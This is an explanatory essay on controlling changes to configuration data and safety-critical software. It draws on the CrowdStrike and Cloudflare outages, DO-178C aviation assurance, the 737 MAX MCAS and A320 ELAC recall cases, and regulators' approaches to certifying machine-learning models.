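Immutable servers still depend on data that changes, such as an online shop's orders, external settings and the temporary state of running programs. *Immutable Server* made an exception for this data. Teams that followed the article's advice moved most of it off the servers.

Some of the changeable data controls what the servers do. Suppose a program gives each visitor a score from 0 to 100 and blocks anyone who scores below a number in a settings file. If the number is 0, the program blocks nobody, and if it is 101, the program blocks everybody. The program's hash is the same in both cases. CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025 each caused a worldwide outage by sending new data to software that hadn't changed.

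### Where the data went

Teams can move a database to a service that another company runs, such as Amazon's. They can keep files on storage that they detach from the old server and attach to its replacement. *Immutable Server* also suggests that servers send their logs to a central machine and read their settings from a central registry. It advises teams to keep these settings few and to test changes to them automatically.

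Feature flags are another kind of changeable data. They turn part of a program on or off while it runs, often for chosen customers. A team can install new code on every server on Monday and switch it on from a web page on Thursday, without building a new image.

Kubernetes keeps a database of which containers should be running and with what settings. It repeatedly compares this record with what is running, then starts or stops containers until the two match. Each container may come from an approved image that nobody can edit, but anyone who can edit the record can replace all the containers.

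Drift has also moved from servers to the declarations that define them. Infrastructure as Code, a website about managing servers this way, describes teams that keep one copy of the declarations for testing and another for the live service. When someone fixes the live copy but not the test copy, later tests run on a system that customers never use. The site recommends a single shared copy, with parameters for necessary differences. Those parameters are also changeable data, but there are far fewer of them to watch.

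### CrowdStrike's rules file

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, where a serious error stops the whole computer. CrowdStrike tested each new version, submitted it for Microsoft's certification and released it in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But Falcon also reads files of rules that describe suspicious behaviour, and CrowdStrike sent new rules to everyone at once.

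On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, and kept working.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February 2024 the company added a new kind of rule for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. The definition of these rules listed 21 inputs, or pieces of information that a rule could check, but the program supplied only 20.

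Nobody noticed the missing input for five months because the first rules had a wildcard, a pattern that accepts anything, in the 21st position, so the program never needed that input. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard there.

One of the new rules on 19 July required a particular value in the 21st position. The file passed CrowdStrike's automatic checker, which was also built on the assumption that the program would supply 21 inputs. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, read past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

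Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so many computers crashed again at every restart until someone removed the file by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows installations were back online.

Microsoft's certification could not have prevented the crashes, because the certification tests run Falcon with whichever rules files are current at the time. The certificate therefore covers only that combination, and each later rules file creates a new one that Microsoft has never tested. CrowdStrike correctly stresses that the rules are configuration data and not code, but they still crashed computers.

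The program did have faults, and better control of the code would have prevented the crash. Five of the six findings in the company's analysis concern the program, the checker or the tests, and the last concerns how CrowdStrike released the rules. Staged release would still have helped, because it limits the damage from faults that nobody has thought to test for. If CrowdStrike had tried the file on 1% of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company now releases rules in stages and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

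### Cloudflare's feature file

Many websites route their traffic through Cloudflare, which speeds up delivery and blocks attacks. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model depends on a file of features, the traits it uses to make that estimate. A database query generated this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to its whole network so that the service could keep up with new bots (Cloudflare, 2025).

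The outage of 18 November 2025 developed in four steps:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database, to make it more secure and reliable.
2. The query that built the file asked for the columns of a certain table but didn't specify which database to look in. Under the old permissions it found one set of columns. Under the new ones it found duplicates and listed them as extra features.
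3. Cloudflare's distribution system sent the oversized file to machines around the world.
4. The software there could hold at most 200 features, because it reserved memory in advance. The file exceeded the limit, the code had no way to handle the error, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

The limit had seemed generous because the model normally used about 60 features. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but the number of features more than tripled, from about 60 to more than 200.

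Engineers were updating the database gradually, a normally sensible precaution that made this fault harder to find. At first only some parts of the database produced bad files, so the network failed, recovered and failed again, and staff suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to go down at the same time. At 14:24 the engineers stopped the automatic file updates and substituted an old file. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything worked by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

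For customers on an older version of the software, the service gave every request a bot score of zero instead of returning error pages, so websites that blocked bots also turned away real visitors.

Someone had approved a change to database permissions, but no one had approved the file that a query then generated, which caused the Cloudflare outage. At one file every five minutes, the query could produce about 105,000 files a year, each of which could change how the same approved program behaved. A procedure that covers only the program would not have examined any of these files.

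### Whether Cloudflare's changes worked

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, before it had finished its repairs. Its engineers were enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a tool for building websites. While releasing that change gradually, they noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the larger buffer. They switched the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. This exposed a coding error that had gone unnoticed for years, and websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic failed for about 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

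Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan from later that month, noted that both outages involved configuration changes, which skipped the safeguards for software releases. The company released software to its own employees first, then to growing shares of customers, and could reverse a bad release automatically. Cloudflare decided to put configuration changes through the same stages and conceded that releasing them almost instantly is "rarely necessary".

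In May 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work. According to its *Code Orange* follow-up, a new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes, releases them gradually and reverses them if the network's health declines. Where possible, software that receives unreadable data now keeps using the last good version. Automated code reviews also flag the command that turned November's oversized file into a crash. Cloudflare says the same bad file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

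Cloudflare had two incidents while it was making these reforms. In January, an automated configuration error at its Miami site misdirected internet traffic for 25 minutes (Herdes and Strickx, 2026, *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*). The second incident, in February, arose from the reforms themselves.

Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which tells other networks where to send traffic for those addresses. Staff removed unwanted address ranges by hand, and Cloudflare wanted to automate this. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the new cleanup task was supposed to request only the ranges awaiting deletion. Because of a bug, the server treated this as a request for every range, and the task began deleting them all.

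An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 ranges, and restoring them all took until late that evening. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that a system meant to improve reliability had contributed to the failure. But three-quarters of the ranges survived because the task worked through them gradually. That supports the main idea behind the reforms, even though a person had to notice the problem and step in.

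There is little evidence about the finished system, but neither of two incidents in November 2026 resembles the outages of 2025. APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare incident* (2026) records a minor delay in firewall updates on 25 November. The next day, customers had trouble reaching the control panel, but the problem didn't affect cached files or security features on the network, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026).

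But six months without a severe failure doesn't prove much. Before November 2025, Cloudflare had gone more than six years without a failure that severe. If one happens every six years on average, any given half-year has about a 92% chance of passing without one, with or without reforms. The design looks like a clear improvement, but its effect will take years to show up in the company's record.

### How many outages begin with configuration

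Estimates of configuration's share of outages range from a small fraction to about half, partly because researchers count different things. Google records both an outage's trigger, the event that set it off, and its root cause. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of its reports from 2010 to 2017. New program files triggered 37% of the outages, and configuration changes triggered 31%. Software was the most common root cause, at 41%, while configuration wasn't among the top five. Under this system, CrowdStrike's crash would have new configuration as its trigger and a software fault as its root cause.

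Higher and lower figures come from weaker samples. For *Reading postmortems*, the programmer Dan Luu searched for public accounts of global outages and found that configuration changes had caused about half, though he warns that public accounts aren't representative. TechInformed's *Software bugs, misconfigs behind most tech outages* reports on 184 major failures since 1961. Configuration and deployment errors caused 16% of them, and bugs caused 38%. That collection goes back to a time when few companies could change a setting on thousands of machines at once.

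Studies differ even about one company. In *Cloud Uptime Archive*, configuration was the most common stated cause of incidents in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. But *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), a study of Microsoft's cloud by Liu and colleagues, describes very few configuration errors. The researchers thought Microsoft's tools might catch such errors before release. Mistakes about data format were one of the largest groups of software bugs they found. CrowdStrike's miscount, a mismatch between two parts of a system over the data passing between them, was much the same kind of mistake.

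*Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* (Surfing Complexity blog, 2021) gives another reason for caution. It suggests that operators of mature systems can get most of the behaviour they want by changing settings, so they rarely need to change the code. Many configuration outages might then be a sign of maturity, though the author wonders whether this idea is too clever. A reader added that if a team hides faulty new code behind a feature flag, the outage starts when someone turns the flag on, and it may be recorded as a configuration failure.

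None of these figures measures the risk of a single change. If Google made ten configuration changes for every new program file, its percentages would mean that each configuration change was about one-twelfth as likely to trigger an outage as each new program file. If it made equal numbers of both, the two risks would be similar.

Google's figures are still the most useful here, because they come from a large sample recorded in a standard form. They suggest that if the company had perfectly controlled its program files but not its configuration, it would have removed little more than a third of the triggers. Many outages involve neither program files nor configuration, and Donnellan and colleagues found that power failures were still the leading cause of serious data-centre outages.

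### What central storage makes possible

Moving changeable data off the servers was still worthwhile. Nobody can list all the settings scattered over a thousand disks, but if they are in one registry, a team can back them up, record who changed them and test a change before releasing it. Snapstone works only because Cloudflare's configuration passes through channels the company knows about. In November 2025, once engineers knew which file was at fault, they could also repair a worldwide network by putting one old file into one queue.

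A central store also delivers mistakes to every machine, as it did in that outage. It helps with recovery only if it keeps a separate record of what people approved. In February 2026, one Cloudflare database held both the settings that customers had chosen and the data that the network was acting on. The faulty task deleted some of each, so engineers had to work out what had been there before. Tuber and Trumic say that Cloudflare will take snapshots of the database and release them in stages, as it does with software, so that the network can return to an earlier snapshot if the database goes wrong again. The company also plans an automatic cut-off for deletions that are unusually fast or broad.

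The best argument against strict control is that some data loses its value quickly. A rule that detects a new attack is most useful before the attack spreads, and CrowdStrike separated its rules from its program so that it could respond to new attacks without releasing new code. Requiring weeks of approval for each rule would leave customers exposed to attacks the company already knew how to stop.

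Staging can be much faster than that. A company could send new rules to 1% of computers for ten minutes, then to 10% for another twenty, and then to the rest, so the last customers would wait half an hour. CrowdStrike's file crashed a computer the next time Windows reported a message of the relevant kind, so even a trial this short would probably have exposed it. A fault triggered only by a rare event, like the one at Knight Capital, could still get through.

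Cloudflare's December outage also weakens the case for instant release. The urgent change, which protected customers from the React flaw, was already going out gradually. The change that caused the outage only switched off a testing tool and could have waited. Meta's *Trust but canary* (2026) describes how the company also releases configuration changes gradually, with health checks at each stage.

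Companies need a fast way to undo mistakes. Cloudflare's correction in December reached its whole network in about a minute, through the same system that had spread the fault. One reasonable compromise is to release all new data in stages and reserve instant release for emergencies. But the December fault also came through an emergency control. Cloudflare correctly followed its standard procedure for switching off troublesome rules, which had worked several times before but had never been tried on that type of rule.

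## Approving changes to flight software on airliners

Aviation regulators want manufacturers to get changes to flight software approved before anyone flies with them. Cloudflare can withdraw a bad setting from its whole network in about a minute, but nobody can do that for an airliner in flight. Regulators and manufacturers have worked this way for decades, and accident investigators have described the failures in unusual detail.

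The main standard for this software is DO-178C, which the US non-profit RTCA published in December 2011. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepts DO-178C as one way to show that software meets its rules. A manufacturer may propose another way, but if it chooses DO-178C, it has to follow every part that applies.

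### Five levels of severity

The work starts with a safety assessment of the system the software belongs to. Engineers consider each way a function could fail, or act when it shouldn't, and the worst consequence determines the software's level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
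| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

At Level A, someone other than the author has to check the work for 30 of the 71 objectives.

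The Level A test rule is stricter than it looks. Suppose a program raises panels on the wings after landing if the pilot has armed them and either the wheels are spinning or the aircraft's weight is on them. Testers have to show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. That takes at least four tests:

| Armed | Wheels spinning | Weight on wheels | Panels rise |
|---|---|---|---|
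| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in whether the pilot has armed the panels, so they show that arming matters. The first and third rows do the same for spinning wheels, and the last two for weight. A decision with 20 conditions has more than a million combinations, but 21 tests can be enough to meet the rule, so the rest may never be tested.

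### Tracing code and keeping the approved version

DO-178C also requires developers to trace each system requirement to more detailed software requirements, then to the lines of code that carry them out and the tests that check them. Reviewers follow these links in both directions to find requirements that have no code and code that has no requirement. Developers have to remove any code without a requirement or show that nothing can switch it on by accident. A rule like this would have forced Knight Capital to deal with Power Peg, which stayed in its program for nine years after the firm stopped using it. Nobody can trace a single weight in a neural network to a requirement, which is one reason aviation regulators are drafting separate rules for learned models.

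At Level A, developers also have to check any machine code the compiler added that doesn't correspond to the source. This partly checks the compiler, though it is meant to find mistakes rather than an attack like Thompson's.

The version that passes becomes a baseline. Anyone who finds a fault in it files a numbered problem report, and reviewers decide whether to change the software. The developer archives the source, the compiler, the build instructions and a list of exact versions, which serves the same purpose as Debian's .buildinfo file. Before approval, a reviewer confirms that the team can regenerate the program from the archive. DO-178C also calls for copies to be kept in separate places. Airliners can fly for decades, and F-Droid's experience suggests that many builds relying on other people's websites would fail long before an airliner retires.

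Mechanics can load many programs without removing the computer from the aircraft. The FAA wants protection against corrupted or partial loads, a way to check the part number afterwards, and a mechanism that prevents loading during flight. Its guidance also covers configuration data, for which a manufacturer needs a process that the FAA has evaluated or one that follows DO-178C. CrowdStrike tested its program thoroughly but its rules only lightly, which would not have met this standard.

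### One small change

Suppose a Level A flight-control program stops using a sensor that disagrees with the others for more than 0.2 seconds. Airlines report that it rejects healthy sensors in turbulence, so the manufacturer wants to raise the limit to 0.3 seconds. The change goes through roughly these steps:

1. An engineer files a problem report that describes the fault and identifies the software version.
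2. The team carries out a change impact analysis. It finds every requirement, line of code and test that depends on the limit, and checks whether the safety assessment relied on the old value.
3. Reviewers approve the change, and engineers update the requirement and then the code.
4. Testers rerun the tests that the analysis identified and look for side effects, such as slower running.
5. The developer rebuilds the program, gives it a new part number, archives it and summarises the analysis for the regulator.

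The second step can turn a small edit into a large job. A faulty sensor can now influence the controls for 50% longer before the program rejects it. If the safety assessment assumed 0.2 seconds, the engineers have to work out how far the aircraft could move in 0.3.

The manufacturer must also classify the change as minor or major. *21.A.90A Scope*, from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on mass, balance, strength, reliability and similar characteristics. Any other change is major. The US rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Classification of changes in type design*, is almost the same. The UK CAA's *GM 21.A.91 Classification of changes to a type certificate (TC)* explains that the classification determines who approves the change and how.

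The UK CAA's *Appendix A to GM 21.A.91 Examples of Major Changes per discipline* gives a more specific test for software. A change to Level A or B code is major if a failure could have major or worse effects, unless the change is to a parameter and stays within a range the developer has already verified. If the manufacturer had tested every limit from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, moving from 0.2 to 0.3 could be minor. Adding one line of code to recognise turbulence would be major.

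In the United States, the manufacturer makes this classification itself. The FAA also allows some manufacturers to approve minor changes before sending it the supporting data. The arrangement saves the regulator from reviewing thousands of trivial changes, but it depends on the manufacturer recognising which changes are not trivial.

### How MCAS grew on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which pushes the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

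In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed turns and could move the stabiliser by at most about 0.6 degrees. It activated only when sensors showed both a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a high force on the aircraft. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that it also needed MCAS at low speeds. It removed the force condition because the force is not high at low speeds, and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees because the stabiliser has less effect at those speeds. A single faulty angle sensor could now activate MCAS, and MCAS could activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

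The larger limit also made an old assumption about how quickly pilots would react much more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees per second. Under the first design, it reached its limit in just over two seconds, so a pilot who reacted after four seconds faced the same 0.6 degrees of movement as one who reacted after ten. Under the second design, the pilot who reacted after four seconds faced about 1.1 degrees, and the one who reacted after ten faced the full 2.5.

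The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020) describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee's majority staff found that Boeing had withheld the test result from the FAA.

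The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, each within about twelve minutes of take-off, killing 346 people in total. Both times, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

Testing the code against its requirements could not have prevented this. If the program is required to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees when the angle reading is high, it passes the test even if it does so on a false reading. Under DO-178C, the requirements and the severity level come from the safety assessment, so Boeing and then the FAA should have caught the change by re-examining that assessment.

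Boeing reconsidered the hazard internally and left its rating unchanged, on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the stronger version of MCAS. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification to an existing system and said it would rarely activate, so the FAA had not given it special attention.

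An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reached similar conclusions. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing had not updated the certification documents when MCAS changed, and that information about MCAS was spread across many documents and went to separate groups. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that the panel found nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function during certification, and that the FAA had delegated too much of the work to Boeing. The panel also found "undue pressures" on some of the Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). DW adds that the FAA lacked the staff and expertise to oversee how MCAS changed the aircraft's handling.

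The increase also happened before the FAA had approved any version of MCAS, and the rules for minor and major changes compare a new design with an approved one. The FAA's engineers had the earlier description and no reliable way to learn that it was out of date. A simple remedy would have been to record a limit of 0.6 degrees and require any increase to be reported.

Congress adopted something close to this in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that move important flight controls without a pilot's command, and report later changes that would materially alter what they disclosed. The FAA must also reassess systems at several points during certification.

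Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two angle sensors and to activate only once for each high reading. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes an independent team's review of the new version. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it.

### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in calm air, slightly injuring 22 people. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, published by the French accident investigation agency BEA, says that the autopilot corrected the pitch-down after four or five seconds. RNZ (2025) and other news organisations reported a sharp loss of altitude, but the official preliminary account reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025) puts the loss at about 100 feet.

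Airbus traced a possible cause to the ELACs, two computers that control the elevators on the tail and the ailerons on the wings. The computers were running software version L104. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls needed. A particle from space can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1, or the reverse. In the worst case, the elevators could move strongly enough to overstress the aircraft's structure.

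With the L104 safety upgrade, Airbus wanted to prevent loss of control, the leading cause of fatal airline accidents in the past 20 years. According to Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024), the upgrade kept some protections working after certain equipment failures. It also limited how far the nose could rise if a pilot kept pulling back after other protections had failed.

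### Why the return to L103+ was quick

The remedy was to go back to the previous version, L103+. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) gave airlines these instructions on 28 November for aircraft that could load software directly:

1. Read the part number on both ELACs to see whether they have L104.
2. Load L103+ into the first computer and check that its part number is now correct.
3. Do the same for the second computer.

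Airbus estimated that the work would take three hours of labour and told airlines to do it before the next flight. EASA made it compulsory with an emergency directive the same day, allowing up to three flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base. On 1 December, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the modification.

The part numbers made this speed possible because airlines could use them to identify the affected computers without examining the code, and mechanics could use them to confirm each repair. Airbus also had an approved earlier version that worked on the same hardware, so it didn't have to design and test a correction over a weekend. Knight Capital made matters worse by returning to its old program, because the incoming orders had changed. Nothing on the A320 seems to have depended on L104 in that way.

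A strict anti-rollback counter like those on phones would have blocked this repair. Phone manufacturers worry mainly about attackers reinstalling old, flawed versions, while Airbus needed an old version because the new one had introduced a flaw. A system that faces both risks needs a way to authorise a specific rollback.

In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the FAA estimated that the work would cost $255 in labour per aircraft, or $140,250 for the approximately 550 US aircraft that might need it. The estimate excludes the cost of replacement parts and cancelled flights. Some older aircraft couldn't load the software and needed different computers. Industry sources told RNZ that about two-thirds of the affected jets needed only the quick return to older software. ARY News' *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus* reports that the Colombian airline Avianca stopped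 taking bookings for travel dates up to 8 December.

When airlines returned to an approved version, they also lost the protections that L104 had added, so the old weaknesses came back. This was reasonable, since a computer that might break the aircraft is worse than one without the newest safeguards.

The order banned L104 only on the aircraft Airbus listed, which were the newer A320neo family and older models with upturned wingtips or a function that reduces the load on the wings. Other older aircraft could keep it. The same file was acceptable on some aircraft and prohibited on others because the approval applied to a combination of software, computer and airframe.

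### One version on thousands of aircraft

The recall was so large because thousands of aircraft shared one program. Each aircraft's second ELAC ran the same software as the first, so it had the same weakness. To guard against this kind of problem, Airbus designed the A320 with another group of flight-control computers that has different hardware and software. If one group fails, the other can still control the aircraft. An airline that installs the same ELAC version throughout its fleet has no comparable protection against having the whole fleet grounded.

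Such a rare fault would have been hard to find in testing. If it appeared once in every 10 million flight hours, a test programme of 2,000 hours would have about a one in 5,000 chance of encountering it. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying nine hours a day, would encounter it roughly every six months. Airbus was already offering L104 in 2024, so releasing it to a few aircraft for a month or two might well have revealed nothing.

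The cause is still uncertain. Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?* quotes a BBC article reporting that Airbus tested several explanations and ruled out all except a flipped bit. A particle that flips a bit leaves no trace, so nobody can confirm the cause directly. Airbus told the BBC that its software fix rapidly refreshes the corrupted value before it can affect the controls.

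Dewi Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, discusses the incident in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). He suspects that L104 added a function that the computer's other channels didn't check, and that the program didn't protect the data well enough, but he calls this a guess. The US investigation was still open in May 2026. When Daniels worked on the A380's landing gear, his team kept three copies of every critical value so the program could detect a flipped bit and restore the right number. Regulators have known about this hazard for years and have published guidance on it.

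EASA replaced its emergency order in July 2026, more than seven months after the rollback, which had taken a weekend. The agency had published a draft for consultation in April. The replacement, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), still describes the ELAC malfunction as only a "possible contributing factor". It also permits later versions without the fault if Airbus has approved them for installation, and it requires airlines to amend the aircraft's flight manual within seven days.

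### The accident record

DO-178C and its predecessors have an excellent record on the narrow question of whether programs do what their requirements specify. Investigators have not found, in any well-known fatal airliner accident, that approved flight software failed to meet its requirements.

Accidents and near-accidents have mostly exposed requirements that were wrong or incomplete. MCAS is the worst case. In 2008 a Qantas A330 pitched down twice off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. One of its data units had sent brief bursts of false readings in a pattern that the flight-control program's filter didn't cover. Australian investigators found no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours by A330s and the related A340s.

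Errors in the data a program uses can be dangerous too. In 2015 an Airbus A400M, a military transport, crashed on a test flight near Seville, killing four people. Someone had accidentally erased calibration data for three of its four engines during a software installation, and the engine computers couldn't interpret their sensor readings without it.

Software has probably prevented many more deaths than it has caused. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) credits the automatic limits on its computer-controlled aircraft with helping to reduce fatal loss-of-control accidents by 90%, compared with aircraft that have conventional controls. Airbus sells these aircraft, which are also newer and better equipped in other ways, so the limits may account for only part of the reduction. But Boeing and Airbus both had good reasons to add software that could override or assist a pilot, and refusing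 every such change would also have led to deaths.

The usual accident statistics don't measure how much harm software does, because they classify accidents by what happened to the aircraft. Airbus attributes 68% of fatal accidents from 2005 to 2025 to loss of control, flying into terrain and leaving the runway. An accident like those of the MAX would normally count as loss of control, even if software helped cause it.

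### What approval costs

Reliable figures for the cost of certifying software are scarce. The percentages that circulate come mostly from consultants and companies that sell testing tools. Manufacturers rarely publish their budgets, and the cost of certification is hard to separate from the cost of work that a careful company would do anyway.

In 2003, the researchers James Jones and Mary Jean Harrold reported that a company needed seven weeks to run a full set of tests for a product of about 20,000 lines of code. The tests met the coverage rule that DO-178C applies at Level A. Computers are faster now, but the figure shows why engineers use impact analysis to choose which tests to repeat, and why they prefer to collect many small corrections into one release.

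That can leave airlines with known faults for years. In November 2024 the Canadian airline WestJet encountered a fault in the 737 MAX's flight management software, which plans and follows the route. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* reports that the fault could disengage an automatic guidance system during an aborted landing. A 2026 AirPro News headline, *Boeing 737 MAX Navigation Glitch Delays Fix Until 2028*, gives 2028 as the date for a fix. The FAA decided in October 2026 that the fault was not a safety risk, because pilots keep full control and the cockpit indications are clear.

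Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions*, reports that US airlines had already avoided the new version for years because of this fault and others. They kept using a version from nearly a decade earlier because they preferred problems they knew to new ones. The newest models, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, rely on the latest software, so this option isn't available for them. The FAA's review of the fault complicated the MAX 10's certification at a late stage.

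Regulators sometimes order a workaround when a correction isn't ready. In 2015 the FAA learned that the Boeing 787's generator controllers would shut down after 248 days of continuous power because a counter in each one would exceed its maximum value. A common type of counter has a maximum of 2,147,483,647, which it reaches in 248.6 days if it counts hundredths of a second. The 787's four main controllers have the same software, so if mechanics switched them all on at the same time, they would all shut down together and the aircraft would lose its main electrical power, even in flight.

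The FAA ordered airlines to switch the Boeing 787's power off and on at least every 120 days until Boeing had new software. Restarting an aircraft is much easier than changing approved code, and the 120-day interval left a wide margin. But the aircraft's safety depended on maintenance staff remembering to restart it. Similar orders followed in 2016 and 2020 for other 787 systems, with intervals of 21 and 51 days. In 2017 EASA ordered airlines to restart some Airbus A350s at least every 149 hours.

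A workaround is safe only if people know about the fault. The 737 MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that a software error kept the warning from working on most of the fleet. The House committee found that Boeing decided to delay the fix until a software update planned for 2020, and told neither the FAA nor its customers about the fault until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing considered the warning unnecessary for safe flight. Indonesian investigators later listed the lack of a warning as a contributing factor in the crash, because the warning could have helped mechanics find the faulty sensor.

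## Medical and aviation rules for locked and changing models

Engineers write flight software line by line, but a training program sets the weights of a neural network, often adjusting millions at once, until the network gives good answers on its training examples. Aviation and medical regulators have had to decide how to approve such a model and what to do when its maker wants to change it. Both started with models that stay fixed in use.

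### Why the usual checks fail

Suppose a neural network detects other aircraft in camera images. The code that runs it can be very short. It multiplies numbers from the image by the weights, adds the results, replaces negative sums with zero, and repeats this for each layer. Processing a single image will run every statement and almost certainly produce both negative and positive sums. That comes close to meeting the strictest coverage rule in DO-178C, but the same would be true if the weights were random.

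Engineers also can't trace a requirement such as "detect a light aircraft two kilometres away" to particular weights, because it depends on all of them together. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) accepts that requirements may not fully describe how a learned system behaves, and that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and training that produced it. In 2021 a joint committee of the US standards body SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, listed reasons why engineers can't rely on existing standards for AI in SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*.

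### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA's alternative is learning assurance. The Air Current, an aviation news site, defines it as activities meant to give confidence that the training data are correct and complete, and that the model will perform well on data it hasn't seen. EASA worked out the details with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops learned systems for aircraft.

Aerospace engineers usually draw development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. Training a model adds a second dip in the middle, which turns the V into a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, set out the steps and discuss a Daedalean system that spots other aircraft with a camera. For that system, the process would go roughly like this:

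1. Engineers specify what the system must detect, at what distances, and in what weather and light.
2. They collect and label images that cover those conditions, and set some aside for the final test.
3. They choose the measures of accuracy, the designs to try, and the computers and software for training.
4. They train several models and pick the best, without using the final test images.
5. They run the chosen model on the test images and pass its failures to the people doing the safety assessment.
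6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the one used for training.
7. They measure speed, memory use and accuracy again, because the conversion can change the model's answers.
8. Independent reviewers check that the data matched the requirements and that the team used them correctly throughout.
9. The engineers test the complete system against the original requirements.

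The conversion in step 6 also produces a new file with a new hash, so checking against the trained model's hash would not show that the aircraft has the right software. The approved baseline has to cover the trained model, the converted file, the data and the training procedure.

Testing on unseen images provides only limited evidence. If the model makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent images, the team can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At ten images a second, that rate would still mean about 11 mistakes an hour, which is a good reason to surround the model with ordinary software. Cima and colleagues discuss trackers, which combine detections from successive images, and monitors, which check whether an image resembles those the team prepared for.

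### Where the aviation rules stand

The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety distinguishes learned AI, which finishes learning before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. A regulator can test a learned system and treat each retrained version as a proposed change. A learning system can change after it passes its tests, so the version in use may no longer be the one the regulator tested.

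The first certification efforts therefore concentrate on frozen models, according to The Air Current. The SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing a joint standard for machine-learning systems, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its first version covers only frozen models trained on labeled examples. This restriction limits little for a system that detects aircraft, because the manufacturer can still collect images from flights, train a better version on the ground and submit it for approval.

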